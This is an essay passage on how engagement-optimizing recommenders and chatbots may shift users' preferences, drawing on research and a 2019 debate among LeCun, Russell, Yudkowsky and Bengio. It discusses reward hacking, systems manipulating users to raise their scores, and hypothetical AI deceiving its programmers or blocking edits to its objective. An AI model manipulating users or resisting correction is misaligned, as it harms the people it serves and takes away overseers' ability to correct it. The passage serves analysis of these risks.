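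In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll and colleagues, including Dragan and Russell, limited the claim to systems trained to optimize over a long horizon, which they argue have a direct incentive to make people's preferences easier to satisfy. They propose using past interactions to predict, before a new recommender is deployed, how it would change its users. Designers could then penalize changes that fall outside a "safe" range, which could be based on how people would have changed without the system. They tested this in simulations, so their results don't show that any platform has changed its users this way.

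The evidence from real platforms doesn't support the stronger claim. *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) describes the evidence for such effects as mixed, and the large study of YouTube browsing histories found no average drift towards radical content. But the incentive to change people may be growing, because YouTube's newer ranking network adds up satisfaction beyond the next click. In principle, changing people can raise that total more than it could raise the score of the click maximizer Russell described.

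### The same targets in chatbots

Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google, apply the argument to chatbots in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*. Developers often train chatbots on people's immediate ratings of answers, and Denton and colleagues argue that these ratings miss slow harms such as lost skills and emotional dependence. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists who used AI, in which early productivity gains came with a gradual loss of expertise. They want developers to train for long-term well-being instead.

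This proposal conflicts somewhat with Carroll and colleagues' warning. A chatbot rewarded for a person's satisfaction a year from now has a stronger incentive to change that person than one rewarded for their satisfaction with the next answer. A longer horizon would need limits on how the system may raise its score.

Optimizing over a longer horizon still leaves out people who never use the product. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) separates these two faults in the case of social media, describing engagement as a target with too short a horizon and too narrow a boundary. Running satisfaction surveys for longer doesn't widen the boundary unless someone also surveys non-users. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that alignment methods tend to assume that people and society stay the same, so even a good correction can go out of date.

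Some developers still optimize for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a language model for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, optimized for "social engagement" through 15 rounds of development in 15 months. Engagement rose after launch, and cases in which the model broke its instructions fell by 78%. The developers also monitored safety and warned against relying on a single metric, so they had learned part of the lesson. But the results they highlight don't include whether talking to the model more made people better off.

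### How far does the comparison hold?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, partly support both sides of the 2019 argument. They write that most known cases of reward hacking, in which a system exploits a flaw in its objective, have been benign, and that designers can typically correct the objective. But they prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective based only on outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe. Specifying a safe objective would require an impractically large amount of information.

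In their model, a system is dangerous because it is competent. A clumsy coding agent at an electricity company could hardly get a change accepted, let alone bring down the grid. Mild failures by today's recommenders are therefore poor evidence about far more capable systems. However, the theorem assumes a fixed objective, and LeCun proposed to keep changing it. It is still unclear whether people would notice the problem and be able to act before the damage was done.

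Platforms could see much of what their recommenders did, although they often measured the harm late. LeCun expected engineers to be able to see much of what advanced AI does, too. Yudkowsky thought that an advanced system might deceive its programmers, and he would not want safety to depend on its failing to deceive them.

Managers protecting a metric resisted changes to recommenders' objectives, as did publishers and politicians who had lost their audiences, but no recommender ever did. LeCun argued that machines would be much easier to correct than people, because engineers can modify their objectives directly. Yudkowsky's story ends with an AI that has become too capable for anyone to edit against its will. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee also fails if the optimizer can block an update.

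Platforms also had years to experiment and could reverse a change that went wrong. Facebook took more than two years to stop rewarding the angry reaction, and the delay was survivable. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher in the thread, doubted that such delays would remain survivable. He wrote that as systems and organizations become more powerful, they can exploit a flawed objective more easily and each mistake does more harm, which leaves little time to react. He suspected that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept even the remaining 0.1% risk.

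Bengio, Russell and LeCun disagreed less about the people who set the objectives. Bengio and Russell pointed out that companies can profit from harm to others, and LeCun agreed that aligning corporations with the common good was a problem of law and economics. Bengio suggested fining companies that hurt the common good even when they break no explicit law.
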